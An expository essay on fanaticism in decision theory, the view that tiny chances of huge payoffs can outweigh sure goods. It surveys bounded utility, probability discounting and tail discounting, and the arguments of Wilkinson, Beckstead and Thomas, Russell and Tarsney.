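# Anti-fanaticism: refusing to stake sure goods on tiny chances of huge payoffs, and the case against refusing

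## What fanaticism is, and two ways to reject it

In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that for any sure good, however large, and any positive probability, however small, there is some greater good such that getting it with that probability is better than getting the sure one. Someone who accepts this must be willing to give up a certain benefit for a gamble that will almost certainly yield nothing, provided the prize is big enough. People mostly come to this view because the usual rule for weighing risky options implies it if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. That rule is to multiply each possible gain by its probability and add up the results. For three centuries, mathematicians and philosophers have looked for a way to keep something like it for ordinary choices while avoiding its consequences in extreme cases.

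Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) presents the problem through Dyson's Wager, a case named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. The first hands out bednets against malaria and, the case assumes for simplicity, would certainly prevent one death with the money. The second does speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future of the universe. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, such computers could run blissful minds indefinitely, and there is a tiny probability that this donation alone would bring infinitely many such lives into existence. Wilkinson lets that probability be as low as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ (10¹⁰⁰ is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe). A large enough finite number of lives creates the same difficulty.

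Each option is a prospect, meaning a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each (some authors say "lottery" or "gamble"). A prospect's expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If each life counts as 1, the bednets have an expected value of 1, and research that creates N blissful lives with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ has an expected value of N/10¹⁰⁰, which exceeds 1 when N is greater than 10¹⁰⁰. According to expected value theory, the prospect with the higher expected value is better, so for such an N the research is better, even though choosing it means that someone dies of malaria for what is almost certainly no benefit. Even if the $2,000 would save a billion lives, the research would still be better if N were a billion times larger.

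Wilkinson's definition generalizes the case. Fanaticism is the view that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V large enough that getting V with probability ε, and 0 otherwise, is better than getting v for certain. The 0 is only a point on a scale, so the losing outcome need not be an empty world. It could contain billions of happy lives, as long as the other outcomes are better than it by v and V.

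Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call nearly the same view "recklessness" and give a short proof that it follows from expected value theory if value has no upper limit. If there is no limit, then for any payoff x and any number n, some finite payoff is worth more than n times as much as x. Let n be 1/p, where p is any probability above zero. Some payoff y is then worth more than 1/p times as much as x, so getting y with probability p has a higher expected value than getting x for certain. This holds for every x and p, so fanaticism follows. Anyone who accepts expected value theory but rejects fanaticism therefore has to hold that value has an upper limit. The converse is also true, since under expected value theory fanaticism implies that value has no upper limit.

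Few theories of value set an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. On totalism, which Wilkinson assumes, the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in all the lives it contains, and one can always add more lives. Wilkinson points out that switching to the average does not help much, because a single blissful life, if long enough, can raise the average as high as one likes.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, defines a negative fanaticism, which concerns losses. It holds that for any good outcome, any worse one and any positive probability, there is an outcome so terrible that one should accept the worse outcome for certain rather than a gamble that gives the terrible outcome with that probability and the good one otherwise. A negative fanatic would accept many years of suffering for certain to avoid a minuscule chance of vastly more years of it. Beckstead and Thomas find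 this roughly as counterintuitive as the positive version. They also doubt that one can avoid it by setting a limit on how bad an outcome can be, since further years of a bad life do not seem to become any less bad.

To deny fanaticism is only to deny that one must have these preferences. Anti-fanaticism is stronger: for at least some sure good and some small probability, rationality requires one to prefer the sure good to any greater good at that probability or lower. Tarsney gives the name permissivism to the middle view, on which rationality requires neither kind of preference. A permissivist might allow both, or might allow a person to have no settled preference between the sure thing and the gamble. So an argument against fanaticism is not yet an argument for anti-fanaticism. (Tarsney also states anti-fanaticism in a more general form, for small shifts of probability between much worse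 and much better outcomes.)

### Bounded utility

Economists have mostly favoured a limit on utility, a number attached to each outcome for comparing prospects. Utility rises whenever value rises, but not necessarily in proportion, and expected utility theory compares prospects by expected utility instead of expected value. Utility is bounded if it has upper and lower limits that no outcome can pass. The mathematician Gabriel Cramer suggested an upper limit on the utility of money in 1728. He wrote in a letter, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, that an enormous prize would give him no more pleasure than 10 or 20 million coins.

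An invented example shows how a ceiling on utility works. In it, saving n lives has a utility of n/(n + 1,000,000), which rises with every extra life but never reaches 1. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of lives therefore has an expected utility below 10⁻⁹. Saving one life for certain has a utility of about 10⁻⁶, which is at least about a thousand times higher, however many lives the gamble might save.

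Putting a ceiling on utility is different from ignoring small probabilities. With the same function, a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving 112,000 people is better than saving one person for sure. Expected value gives a similar threshold, favoring the gamble if it could save more than 100,000 people. The ceiling also matters at probabilities that are not small. A million lives have a utility of one half, so saving a million people for sure is better than a 49 percent chance of saving any number. If the formula used a trillion instead of a million, the same awkward result would hold for a trillion lives.

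Diminishing returns would not be enough to avoid fanaticism if utility had no ceiling. If utility were the square root of the number of lives, each further life would add less than the one before, but a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of more than 10²⁰⁰ lives would still be better than one life for certain.

One way to justify a ceiling on utility is to say that value itself is bounded, so that past some point additional happy lives hardly make the world any better. Beckstead and Thomas regard this as the most natural explanation, and they think it has some plausibility for extra years in a single person's life but much less for many other goods. The alternative is to say that value can grow without limit but utility cannot. On this view the trillionth life is as good as the first, and the ceiling reflects an extreme reluctance to gamble with value once one has a lot of it. The two accounts can imply the same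 choices in every case, but they need different defences. The first is a claim about what is good, which a critic can attack by asking whether saving a life matters less because many others are already safe, while the second is a claim about how much caution is reasonable.

The appeal to caution also depends on a contested theory of what caution is. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that expected utility theory misdescribes attitudes to risk, and that a cautious person gives less weight to the probabilities of good outcomes, not less value to the outcomes themselves. In one of her examples the weight is the square of the probability, so a one-in-a-billion chance counts as 10⁻¹⁸. But as Beckstead and Thomas observe, that weight is still positive, so a large enough prize would make the gamble worth taking. On Buchak's formal theory, even a very risk-averse person is still fanatical unless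 utility has a ceiling for some other reason.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The other way to reject fanaticism is to keep the value of the prizes unchanged and treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, proposed this in a letter of 1714, and "Nicolausian discounting" is named after him. His uncle James had already used the term "morally impossible" for events whose probability is too small to matter in practice, and wanted magistrates to set the limit.

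Neugebauer's *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* collects the thresholds early writers proposed for treating small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli considered the St Petersburg game, a series of coin tosses with an infinite expected payoff. He supposed that no sensible person would pay twenty ducats to play, and reasoned that such a person must regard every prize above twenty ducats as impossible. The smallest of those prizes was 32 ducats, with a probability of 1/64, so he treated probabilities of 1/64 or less as zero and valued the game at two and a half ducats. Jean d'Alembert set the threshold at 1/128. The naturalist Buffon argued in 1777 that a healthy man of fifty-six does not worry about dying within the day, although mortality tables put the odds at about 1 in 10,000. He therefore took 1 in 10,000 as the general threshold and 1 in 1,000 for questions of money.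 Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, preferred 1 in 100,000.

These figures differ by a factor of more than 1,500. Nicolaus himself acknowledged to Cramer in 1728 that the limits are not precise, and that one cannot very well count 1/100 as nothing and 1/99 as something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also criticizes Buffon's method for taking what people do disregard as a guide to what they ought to disregard. Neugebauer's experiments suggest that this is a poor guide. His subjects offered the same amounts for all versions of the coin game in which the top prize exceeded 16 euros and had a probability below 1/16, as if the larger prizes did not exist.

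Two recent philosophers have revived the idea. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that one should discount very small probabilities down to zero whatever the stakes, because people who don't can end up, with high probability, poor and close to death for no good reason. Nicholas J. J. Smith's 2014 version is more cautious. Smith holds that for any lottery an agent faces, there is a probability threshold below which the agent need not consider outcomes, and this threshold can differ from one lottery to the next. According to Wilkinson, Smith prefers a reading on which the threshold for a lottery with finitely many outcomes is lower than the probability of its least likely outcome. No outcome of such a lottery is then negligible, not even the 1-in-10¹⁰⁰ prize, so Smith's preferred principle is compatible with fanaticism. It is meant for games with infinitely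 many possible payoffs. The principle also only permits agents to ignore improbable outcomes, while an anti-fanatic needs a principle that forbids counting them.

A discounter must also specify whether the small probabilities to be ignored are those of outcomes, meaning what finally happens, or of states, meaning the ways the world could turn out to be. In a raffle with a million tickets, 900,000 of which pay $10 each, the outcome of winning $10 has a probability of 0.9, so the discounter would not ignore it. But if the drawing of each ticket counts as a separate state, every state has a probability of one in a million, and a rule that ignores states below Buffon's threshold would ignore them all. Dividing the states more coarsely into "a winning ticket" and "a losing ticket" gives a sensible answer, but the rule itself gives no reason to prefer that division. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological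 decision theory*, counts this dependence on how one describes the world among several problems with excluding states. Another is that the agent becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a risk of a bad outcome and an equal risk of a far worse one.

Applying the rule to outcomes instead of states runs into the same problem. Beckstead and Thomas imagine an offer of ten years of happy life with probability 1/2. If "ten happy years" is one outcome, its probability is far above any threshold. But if we divide it into 5,001 equally likely versions that differ slightly in how the years go, each has a probability just under 1 in 10,000. Buffon's rule then implies that someone who describes the offer in this much detail should be indifferent to it, which is plainly wrong. The rule fails altogether when the range of payoffs is continuous. If the length of a person's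 extra life is a random number between 0 and 1 year, every exact length has probability zero, so the rule leaves nothing to compare. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by having it ignore only the best and worst extremes of each prospect, except to break ties. They call this version tail discounting.

Discounters must also decide how to group choices. The lifetime odds of dying in a car crash are about 1 in 100, but the risk on any one drive is below Buffon's threshold, which would seem to make wearing a seatbelt pointless. The forum essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests that wearing a belt expresses a general commitment to reducing the overall risk, rather than a separate calculation for each trip. This gives discounters a reason to wear seatbelts, but they then need an account of which choices belong together, because grouping enough small risks can bring almost any of them back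 above the threshold.

### Three reasons for rejecting fanaticism

Both ways of rejecting fanaticism have drawbacks, so it matters how strong the case for rejecting it is. Most people who reject it do so simply because it seems absurd. Tarsney describes a choice between a hundred years of life, with everything that ordinarily makes a life good, and a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of an even better life and instant death otherwise. Hardly anyone would gamble, no matter how good the better life was. Few would stake a very good future for all sentient life on Earth at the same odds either, if losing meant immediate annihilation.

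Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In others, many people judged an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of catastrophic loss. If people treat 1 percent as zero, he argues, their verdict on fanatical gambles deserves little weight. The evidence weakens the appeal to intuition, though perhaps less than he thinks. The errors concern probabilities that plainly matter, and 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is 94 orders of magnitude smaller than one in a million. Someone insensitive to that difference might overvalue the gamble as easily as undervalue it. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, keeps the commonsense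 verdict and compares theories that hold in ordinary contexts but break down at the extremes to classical mechanics, which works well until masses become tiny or speeds enormous.

Smith argues from the limits of agents rather than from intuitions about cases. Agents make decisions with limited time and computing power, so no norm of decision can demand infinite precision. Everyone accepts the norm that one may ignore outcomes of probability zero. If that norm has a margin of error around zero, one may also ignore outcomes whose probability is below some small ε.

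If ε can vary with the lottery, as it does on Smith's own reading, the argument does not rule out fanaticism. If ε is the same for all lotteries, Wilkinson objects that the reasoning repeats. The permission to ignore probabilities below ε is itself a norm, so it should have a margin of error too, which gives permission to ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and so on up to 1, when one may ignore everything. A defender could answer that the margin applies only once, to the original norm, but Wilkinson sees only ad hoc reasons for that restriction. He also objects that tolerance would permit some very bad gambles. If a one-in-ten chance of a prize is just good enough to take, a tolerant theory must also permit a chance of 0.1 − ε at the same prize, then 0.1 − 2ε, and before long it permits gambles that even expected value theory rules out. His objections defeat this argument for a fixed threshold.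 It remains true that people with limited time cannot consider every remote possibility, but that concerns how they deliberate and does not settle which prospect is better.

Monton argues that a standard defence of maximizing expected value doesn't support taking fanatical gambles. According to that defence, maximizing expected value is a good long-run policy because the average result of a gamble repeated many times will almost certainly be close to its expected value. Monton says that people live only once, and not for long, so nobody has time to repeat a fanatical gamble often enough to have a reasonable chance of winning it, and a person who cares how their life actually goes has good reason to refuse.

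Wilkinson finds this persuasive for choices about one's own life but less so for moral ones. How well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and if they all maximize expected value, the long shots will eventually succeed. Zhao argues similarly in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that when people consider a choice as part of a whole series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to maximize expected value throughout.

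How far this reasoning applies depends on the gambles in the series. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, describes a devil who repeats a bet 20 million times. Each loss puts everyone on Earth through fifty years of agony, and the chance of ever winning is one in a googolplex, a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. Refusing is overwhelmingly likely to be the better policy, even over the whole series. The same is nearly true of Dyson's Wager at its longest odds. If eight billion people each took a 1-in-10¹⁰⁰ gamble every second for a billion years, the chance that even one of them would win is below 1 in 10⁷³. Wilkinson needs vastly more decision-makers than that for the long shots to succeed, and he suggests in a footnote that the world plausibly contains infinitely many. He also grants that a person might reasonably care about the good they actually do, and not only about whether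 their choice belongs to a sensible policy for everyone.

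## Wilkinson's arguments for fanaticism and Russell's replies

If the reasons for rejecting fanaticism are not decisive, the arguments for accepting it matter more. Several of them do not assume expected value theory, so rejecting that theory is not enough to dismiss them. The simplest proceeds by small steps.

In Beckstead and Thomas's story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten happy years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like a good trade because it multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by a tenth of a percent. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

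Someone who thinks the last ticket is worse than the first must either refuse one of the swaps or deny that a series of improvements results in an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas generalize this into the trilemma that every theory of risky prospects is timid, reckless (fanatical) or non-transitive. A timid theory permits turning down an arbitrarily large increase in a payoff to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. On a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set non-transitivity aside and Wilkinson assumes transitivity, which leaves timidity as the only alternative to fanaticism.

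Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to answer a possible defense of timidity, that a slight drop in the chance of an enormous payoff is itself a serious loss. The golden ticket comes up with probability 0.1 and triggers a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers a new mechanism that saves 10,000 lives, but 1 percent of the time it fails and saves only 999. The next model saves 100,000, or 998 when it fails. Each model saves ten times as many people as the last when it works and one fewer when it fails. The thousandth saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives with probability 0.099 and otherwise nobody. A timid theory on which the thousandth model is no better than the original mechanism must reject at least one of the upgrades.

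Wilkinson calls the key premise of the step-by-step argument Minimal Trade-Offs. According to this premise, there is some ratio r below 1 such that, for any payoff at any probability, a large enough increase in value makes up for multiplying the probability by r. Repeating the trade brings the probability as low as one likes, and fanaticism follows by transitivity. But Wilkinson admits that denying the premise has no obvious drawback beyond seeming a little counterintuitive. Anyone with a bounded utility function already denies it. If r is 0.999 and a payoff has a utility above 99.9 percent of the upper bound, no larger payoff can make up for the lower probability.

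### Changing the scale

Wilkinson's next argument relies on Scale Independence, the principle that multiplying every value in two prospects by the same positive number does not change which is better. The utility function n/(n + 1,000,000) from the previous section violates it. With that function, a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives is better than saving one life for certain, because its expected utility is about 10⁻⁵ rather than about 10⁻⁶. Multiplying the numbers of lives by a million reverses the ranking, since saving a million lives for certain has a utility of 0.5, while a 1 percent chance of saving a billion has an expected utility of less than 0.01.

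Other ways of rejecting fanaticism can satisfy Scale Independence, but Wilkinson argues that they then imply that, at some low enough probability, no prize is better than even the most trivial sure benefit. Rejecting fanaticism means holding that, for some probability ε and some value v, no prize at probability ε is better than v for certain. Suppose that some prize at probability ε is better than a thousandth of v for certain. By Scale Independence, a prize 1,000 times as large at probability ε is then better than v for certain, which contradicts the rejection of fanaticism. The same argument applies to any smaller fraction of v.

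However finely we divide the range from ε to 1, there must be two neighbouring probabilities such that no prize at the lower one is better than any benefit at the higher one. Otherwise, a chain of trades like the devil's would lead all the way down to ε. Someone who ignores probabilities below Buffon's threshold, for instance, must prefer a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a headache to a very slightly smaller chance of saving a trillion lives.

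Wilkinson defends Scale Independence by appeal to totalism, on which no unit of value is more fundamental than any other. Nothing in totalism could explain why the utility function contains the number 1,000,000 rather than some other number. This is a problem for totalists who justify a ceiling on utility by appeal to caution, but less of a problem for people who think value itself is bounded, since they reject totalism anyway.

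A critic might add that fanatics also let tiny differences in probability matter enormously, since they think raising the probability of a huge payoff from 0 to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ can outweigh a billion lives. Wilkinson replies that no chance differs in kind from some chance, while two neighbouring positive probabilities differ only in degree.

### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism face an objection similar to the Egyptology objection, which philosophers first raised against the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average wellbeing. On that view, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their happiness affects whether the child would raise or lower the average.

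This argument applies most directly to those who deny Background Independence, the principle that adding the same fixed value to every outcome of two prospects does not change which is better. With the utility function above, saving one life for certain was better than a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number. If we also count 10¹⁰ people who lived in the past, whom the choice cannot affect, they alone bring utility to about 0.9999. Saving one life for certain then adds only about 10⁻¹⁴. Utility can still rise by about 10⁻⁴, so the one-in-a-billion chance can add as much as about 10⁻¹³ in expected utility. The gamble is therefore better if it could save more than about 1.1 billion people. A donor who uses this function needs to know how many people lived in the past before deciding whom to help today.

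Beckstead and Thomas have a related argument that covers every timid theory. Suppose a distant galaxy will contain n people with probability p, whatever anyone here does. In our galaxy, one project would create n people with a tiny probability q, and only if the distant galaxy is empty. A second project would create N people if and only if the distant galaxy has people, so it would succeed with probability p. Let N be a trillion times n, and p a trillion times q. The second project seems obviously better, because it has a far greater chance of creating far more people. But across both galaxies, it gives n + N people with probability p, while the first gives n people with the slightly higher probability p + q. A timid theory implies that in some such case the slight drop in probability outweighs the enormous gain in people.

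Some anti-fanatics, such as tail discounters, can accept Background Independence. Tail discounters average only the non-extreme outcomes, and adding a fixed amount to every outcome raises that average by the same amount. Wilkinson argues against these anti-fanatics using stochastic dominance. One prospect stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that the dominating prospect is better.

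Suppose a donor can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a vast number, and is uncertain how much value the past contained. For any target total value of the world, saving the one life makes the difference to reaching it only if the rest of the world falls short by at most one life. The gamble makes the difference only if it pays off and the rest of the world falls short by at most the size of the prize. So the gamble is at least as likely to reach the target if a shortfall of at most one life is no more than a billionth as likely as a shortfall of at most the prize.

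This can be true for every target at once if the donor's uncertainty is wide enough and the probabilities of extremely good and extremely bad pasts do not shrink too quickly. They shrink too quickly in a normal distribution, but Wilkinson uses a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails. A Cauchy distribution with half its probability within a billion lives of the middle would be wide enough for this choice. If the prize is large enough, the gamble then stochastically dominates the sure life, so even an anti-fanatic must judge it better.

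In this version the donor's choice depends on how uncertain they are about Egypt. Wilkinson concedes that this is less damaging, because people may know enough about Egypt to rule out such distributions. He thinks the next step, the Indology objection, is more damaging. It concerns the Indus Valley civilization (3300 to 1300 BCE), about which archaeologists know less. Suppose that years of research would reveal exactly how much value it contained. Once the donor knows the figure, it is only a fixed amount added to every outcome, so by Background Independence they must go back to judging the gamble no better than the sure life, whatever the figure is. The donor knows in advance that they would withdraw their present judgment that the gamble is better, yet by stochastic dominance they cannot withdraw it now. Wilkinson finds this far more absurd than fanaticism.

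### Russell's reply

Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, finds neither the distant-galaxy argument nor the Indology objection persuasive. He takes the distant-galaxy argument to rest on Separability, the principle that adding the same background to two prospects never changes which is better, even if the background is uncertain.

His counterexample uses the St Petersburg game. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the game creates 2 happy lives if that takes one toss, 4 if two, 8 if three, and so on. Its expected payoff is infinite because each possible number of tosses adds one life to the sum. A second lottery has the same probabilities but creates one fewer life in each case, so its payoffs are 1, 3, 7 and so on. By stochastic dominance, the St Petersburg game is better. Separability then implies that two copies of the game, one here and one in a distant galaxy,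 are better than two copies of the second lottery.

But Russell links the two worse lotteries with one extra coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the nearby lottery creates one life and the distant one creates one fewer than twice as many as the St Petersburg game would. If it lands tails, the numbers are swapped. Each lottery still has the same probabilities of creating 1, 3, 7 and so on, but together they always create as many lives as the two copies of the St Petersburg game. So if only the number of happy lives matters, Separability contradicts stochastic dominance.

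Restricting Separability to prospects with finitely many outcomes removes the contradiction, and the restricted principle is still strong enough for the distant-galaxy argument. Russell leaves open whether the restricted principle is true, but he doubts that anyone has a reason to believe it that wouldn't also support the unrestricted one. Beckstead and Thomas say they can tolerate modest violations of Separability and object only to dramatic ones. Russell thinks that once the general principle fails, people should also put less trust in their intuitions about particular cases.

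Russell's reply to the Indology objection is more damaging. Wilkinson's complaint rests on a principle Russell calls Negative Reflection, which holds that if X would not be better than Y given any possible answer to some question, then X is not better than Y now. The objection's other premises are stochastic dominance, Background Independence and two Compensation principles, according to which good or bad changes far away can always offset changes nearby. Russell proves that these premises together imply fanaticism. He also proves that stochastic dominance and Negative Reflection by themselves imply that fanaticism is false, so the objection's premises cannot all be true.

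Russell gives the full proof in an earlier draft, *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021). It assumes fanaticism and derives a contradiction from two games. If fanaticism is true, there is a list of prizes that grow so fast that a 1/4 chance of the second is better than the first for certain, a 1/8 chance of the third is better than the second for certain, and so on. In game X, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives prize n if that takes n tosses. X is better than any prize on the list because it includes a high enough chance of the next one. Game Y uses a separate coin and gives prize n + 1 for n tosses. Y stochastically dominates X, so Y is better.

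Now suppose the player learns which prize Y paid. X, which is still unplayed, is better than every prize, so Y is not better than X whatever the player learns. By Negative Reflection, Y is not better than X before the player learns the outcome either, which contradicts the verdict from stochastic dominance.

So fanatics also make judgments that they know they would withdraw whatever they learned. Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, lists the related objection that fanatics are vulnerable to money pumps, series of trades that exploit a person's preferences to leave them worse off. The games suggest how one could work, since a fanatic would hand back whatever prize they had just won and pay a small fee to play again. They could have foreseen this before the first toss. A defender of the Indology objection can hardly protest that infinite games are too strange to test a principle on, because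 the background uncertainty in Wilkinson's own argument also has infinitely many possible values.

Negative Reflection has a further problem that does not depend on infinity. Suppose a mountain hike and a theatre show are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good, and that adding a free sticker to either doesn't change this. Compare a gamble that gives the hike and a sticker on heads and the show on tails with one that gives the show on heads and the hike on tails. The gamble with the sticker is better by stochastic dominance. Yet it is not better given heads or given tails, because in each case the two outcomes are incomparable. Russell prefers to deny that such outcomes are incomparable. He also notes that a similar principle about what is "at least as good" avoids this problem and still rules out fanaticism. He thinks there is a good deal to be said for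 that principle, since without it, committing to do whatever turns out best given more information can be worse than choosing without the information.

### The repaired argument

Russell then turns to a weaker principle that could support fanaticism, the Sure Thing Principle. According to this principle, if two prospects are equally good when some event does not happen, then whichever is better when it does happen is better overall. The reasoning is much the same as for the reflection principles, but the Sure Thing Principle does not extend to questions with infinitely many possible answers, and it is consistent with fanaticism.

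He combines it with Background Independence, the Compensation principles and two assumptions. The first is that prospects with the same probabilities of the same outcomes are equally good. The second, Simple Comparability, is that a fifty-fifty gamble between a good outcome and a bad one is always better than, worse than or exactly as good as a neutral baseline. Together, these imply that positive fanaticism, negative fanaticism or both are true.

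Suppose, for example, that the utility of n happy lives is −2⁻ⁿ, which rises from −1 towards a ceiling of 0. This satisfies Background Independence, because adding a fixed number of lives multiplies every utility by the same positive factor and so doesn't change the rankings. The ceiling rules out positive fanaticism. But the formula also has to cover unhappy lives, which count as negative values of n, and for these utility has no floor. Ten unhappy lives have a utility of −1,024, and forty have a utility of about −1.1 trillion. A one-in-a-billion risk of forty unhappy lives is therefore worse than ten unhappy lives for certain, which is an extreme form of negative fanaticism.

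Russell's draft gives a general, three-step proof that if negative fanaticism is false, positive fanaticism is true. If negative fanaticism is false, some outcome is so bad that a fifty-fifty risk of anything else is never worse than it. Background Independence lets one shift this comparison upwards, so for arbitrarily large gains, a fair coin toss between the gain and an equal loss is at least as good as the baseline. If a 1/n chance of some prize is as good as the gain, that chance can replace the gain in the coin toss. Removing the part that yields nothing leaves a 1/(n + 1) chance of the prize and otherwise the loss. Raising every outcome by the size of the loss then gives a 1/(n + 1) chance of a larger prize and otherwise nothing, which is at least as good as the original gain. Repeating this brings the probability as low as one likes, so positive fanaticism is true.

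People who ignore small probabilities can escape this argument because they already reject the Sure Thing Principle. They give no overall weight to an improvement that would occur only in a negligibly unlikely event, even though it matters to them given that the event happens. The argument is a bigger problem for people who maximize a bounded utility, because they accept the Sure Thing Principle and so have to give up either Background Independence or Compensation.

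Russell lists four ways to respond to his results, taking stochastic dominance and transitivity for granted. Someone who keeps a reflection principle must reject fanaticism and also give up Background Independence or Compensation. Without Background Independence, even a past that is fully known can affect what is best now. Without Compensation, part of the universe can run out of room for more value. One could instead drop the reflection principles but keep the Sure Thing Principle. Russell finds this unprincipled because the arguments for the two are so similar. It also still requires giving up Background Independence or Compensation, or accepting some form of fanaticism.

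One can also drop the Sure Thing Principle. Doing so leaves open whether fanaticism is true, but means that extra information can be harmful even in simple cases. Finally, one can give up Simple Comparability. In 2020, Tarsney defended such a theory, in which stochastic dominance is the only requirement for choice under risk and taking a fanatical gamble is neither better nor worse than refusing it.

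Russell does not choose among these and says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true. He does think it has lost one of its attractions. It seemed to come with simple, general principles such as Separability, but fanatics can have only restricted versions of them. Someone with a bounded utility function can keep both Separability and the reflection principles in full by giving up Compensation.

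### A later argument from rescue cases

Since Russell's article, Bottomley and Williamson (2024) have returned to the subject in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, which appeared in *Ethics*, as Wilkinson's article did. Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* offers a new argument that applies only to rescues. A captain can head for a small island with one person on it, which the boat is sure to reach, or for a large island with four people, which it will reach with probability 1/3. Suppose first that the captain does not know who is where, and that each of the five people is equally likely to be the one on the small island. Each person then has a 3/15 chance of survival if the captain heads for the small island and a 4/15 chance if the captain heads for the large one, so the large island is the better choice.

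It should not matter which people the captain saves, so trying to reach the large island is also better when the captain knows where everyone is. The same reasoning works for any number of people on the small island and any positive probability of reaching the large one, provided enough people live on the large island.

This argument should trouble people who ignore small probabilities, because to resist its conclusion they have to ignore, on the group's behalf, a possibility that no member would want ignored. Each member compares only a larger and a smaller chance of the same benefit, and even someone who discounts tiny chances would normally want the larger one.

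Kowalczyk acknowledges a more serious problem when the number of people at risk is infinite. In his example, one rescue plan saves the first person in an infinite row with probability 1/3, the first two with probability 2/9, the first four with probability 4/27, and so on. The other plan saves the same number of people in each possible result, but the groups are separate, starting with the second person and moving down the row. Everyone has a better chance of survival under the first plan, so by Kowalczyk's reasoning it should be better. But his assumption that it does not matter whom one saves makes the two plans equally good.

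## Tail discounting and Tarsney's argument against anti-fanaticism

The arguments so far concern the drawbacks of rejecting fanaticism. Anti-fanatics also need a rule that rejects it in every case where they want to. The best candidate among rules that ignore small probabilities is tail discounting, which Beckstead and Thomas proposed because simpler versions depend on how finely one divides up the outcomes.

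Tail discounting starts with a probability threshold, say 1 percent. A payoff is in a prospect's left tail if the probability of getting that payoff or a worse one is below the threshold. It is in the right tail if the probability of getting that payoff or a better one is below the threshold. Every other payoff is normal. One prospect is better than another if its expected value, given that the payoff is normal, is higher. The tails matter only when two prospects tie. (A payoff that straddles the edge of a tail counts as partly normal and partly extreme.)

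Tail discounting solves the problem of description because dividing an outcome more finely does not change the order of outcomes from worst to best. It also works for continuous payoffs, because a 1 percent threshold removes only the lowest and highest 1 percent of the possibilities, however improbable each exact payoff is.

Breaking ties by looking at the tails keeps the rule consistent with stochastic dominance. In an example from Kosonen, prospect A gives a 50 percent chance of $10 and a 1 percent chance of $100, while B gives a 49 percent chance of $10 and a 2 percent chance of $100. B stochastically dominates A. With a 3 percent threshold, both prospects have the same value once the tails are removed, about $5.10. But B has the higher expected value with the tails included, $6.90 against $6, so the tie-breaking rule favors B.

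Tail discounting causes a problem when people make choices in stages. Suppose someone will receive $1 with probability 0.98. Otherwise, they will choose between nothing and a coin toss that wins $1 or loses $1,000,000. If they reach that choice, they will refuse the toss. At the start, however, a plan to accept the toss has only a 1 percent chance of the huge loss. If they ignore the best and worst 1 percent of outcomes, they will prefer this plan to refusing, however large the loss. Kosonen points out that they would pay a fee to commit themselves to the toss, although they could have followed the same plan for free.

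### Small probabilities and small differences

Tarsney, whose article appeared in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* in November 2024, has a different objection, which applies to bounded utility as well. It starts from the observation that the usual examples of fanaticism are unrepresentative. They compare a sure good with a gamble that almost certainly yields nothing, as in this choice:

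| | Probability 0.999998 | Probability 0.000002 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain | 1 | 1 |
| Long shot | 0 | 1,000,000 |

In a second choice, the big prize already has a nearly even chance. One can either add 1 to whatever happens or raise the probability of the prize from 0.499999 to 0.500001:

| | Probability 0.499999 | Probability 0.500001 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain | 1,000,001 | 1 |
| Higher chance of the prize | 0 | 1,000,000 |

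In both choices, the second option has the higher expected value, by exactly 1. In the second choice, though, no outcome is improbable, and only the difference between the two probabilities of winning the prize is small. Tarsney thinks anyone who finds it fanatical to give up the sure gain in the first choice will feel the same about the second.

Most real decisions resemble the second choice. A voter's candidate, for example, already has an intermediate chance of winning, which the vote would raise very slightly. The alternative is an hour of television that the voter will enjoy whoever wins. People tend to describe voting in such a case as having a tiny probability of making a huge difference. Tarsney replies that we should care about how well things turn out, not how much difference we ourselves make. Barrett thinks instead that a decision theory should discount tiny probabilities of making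 a large difference.

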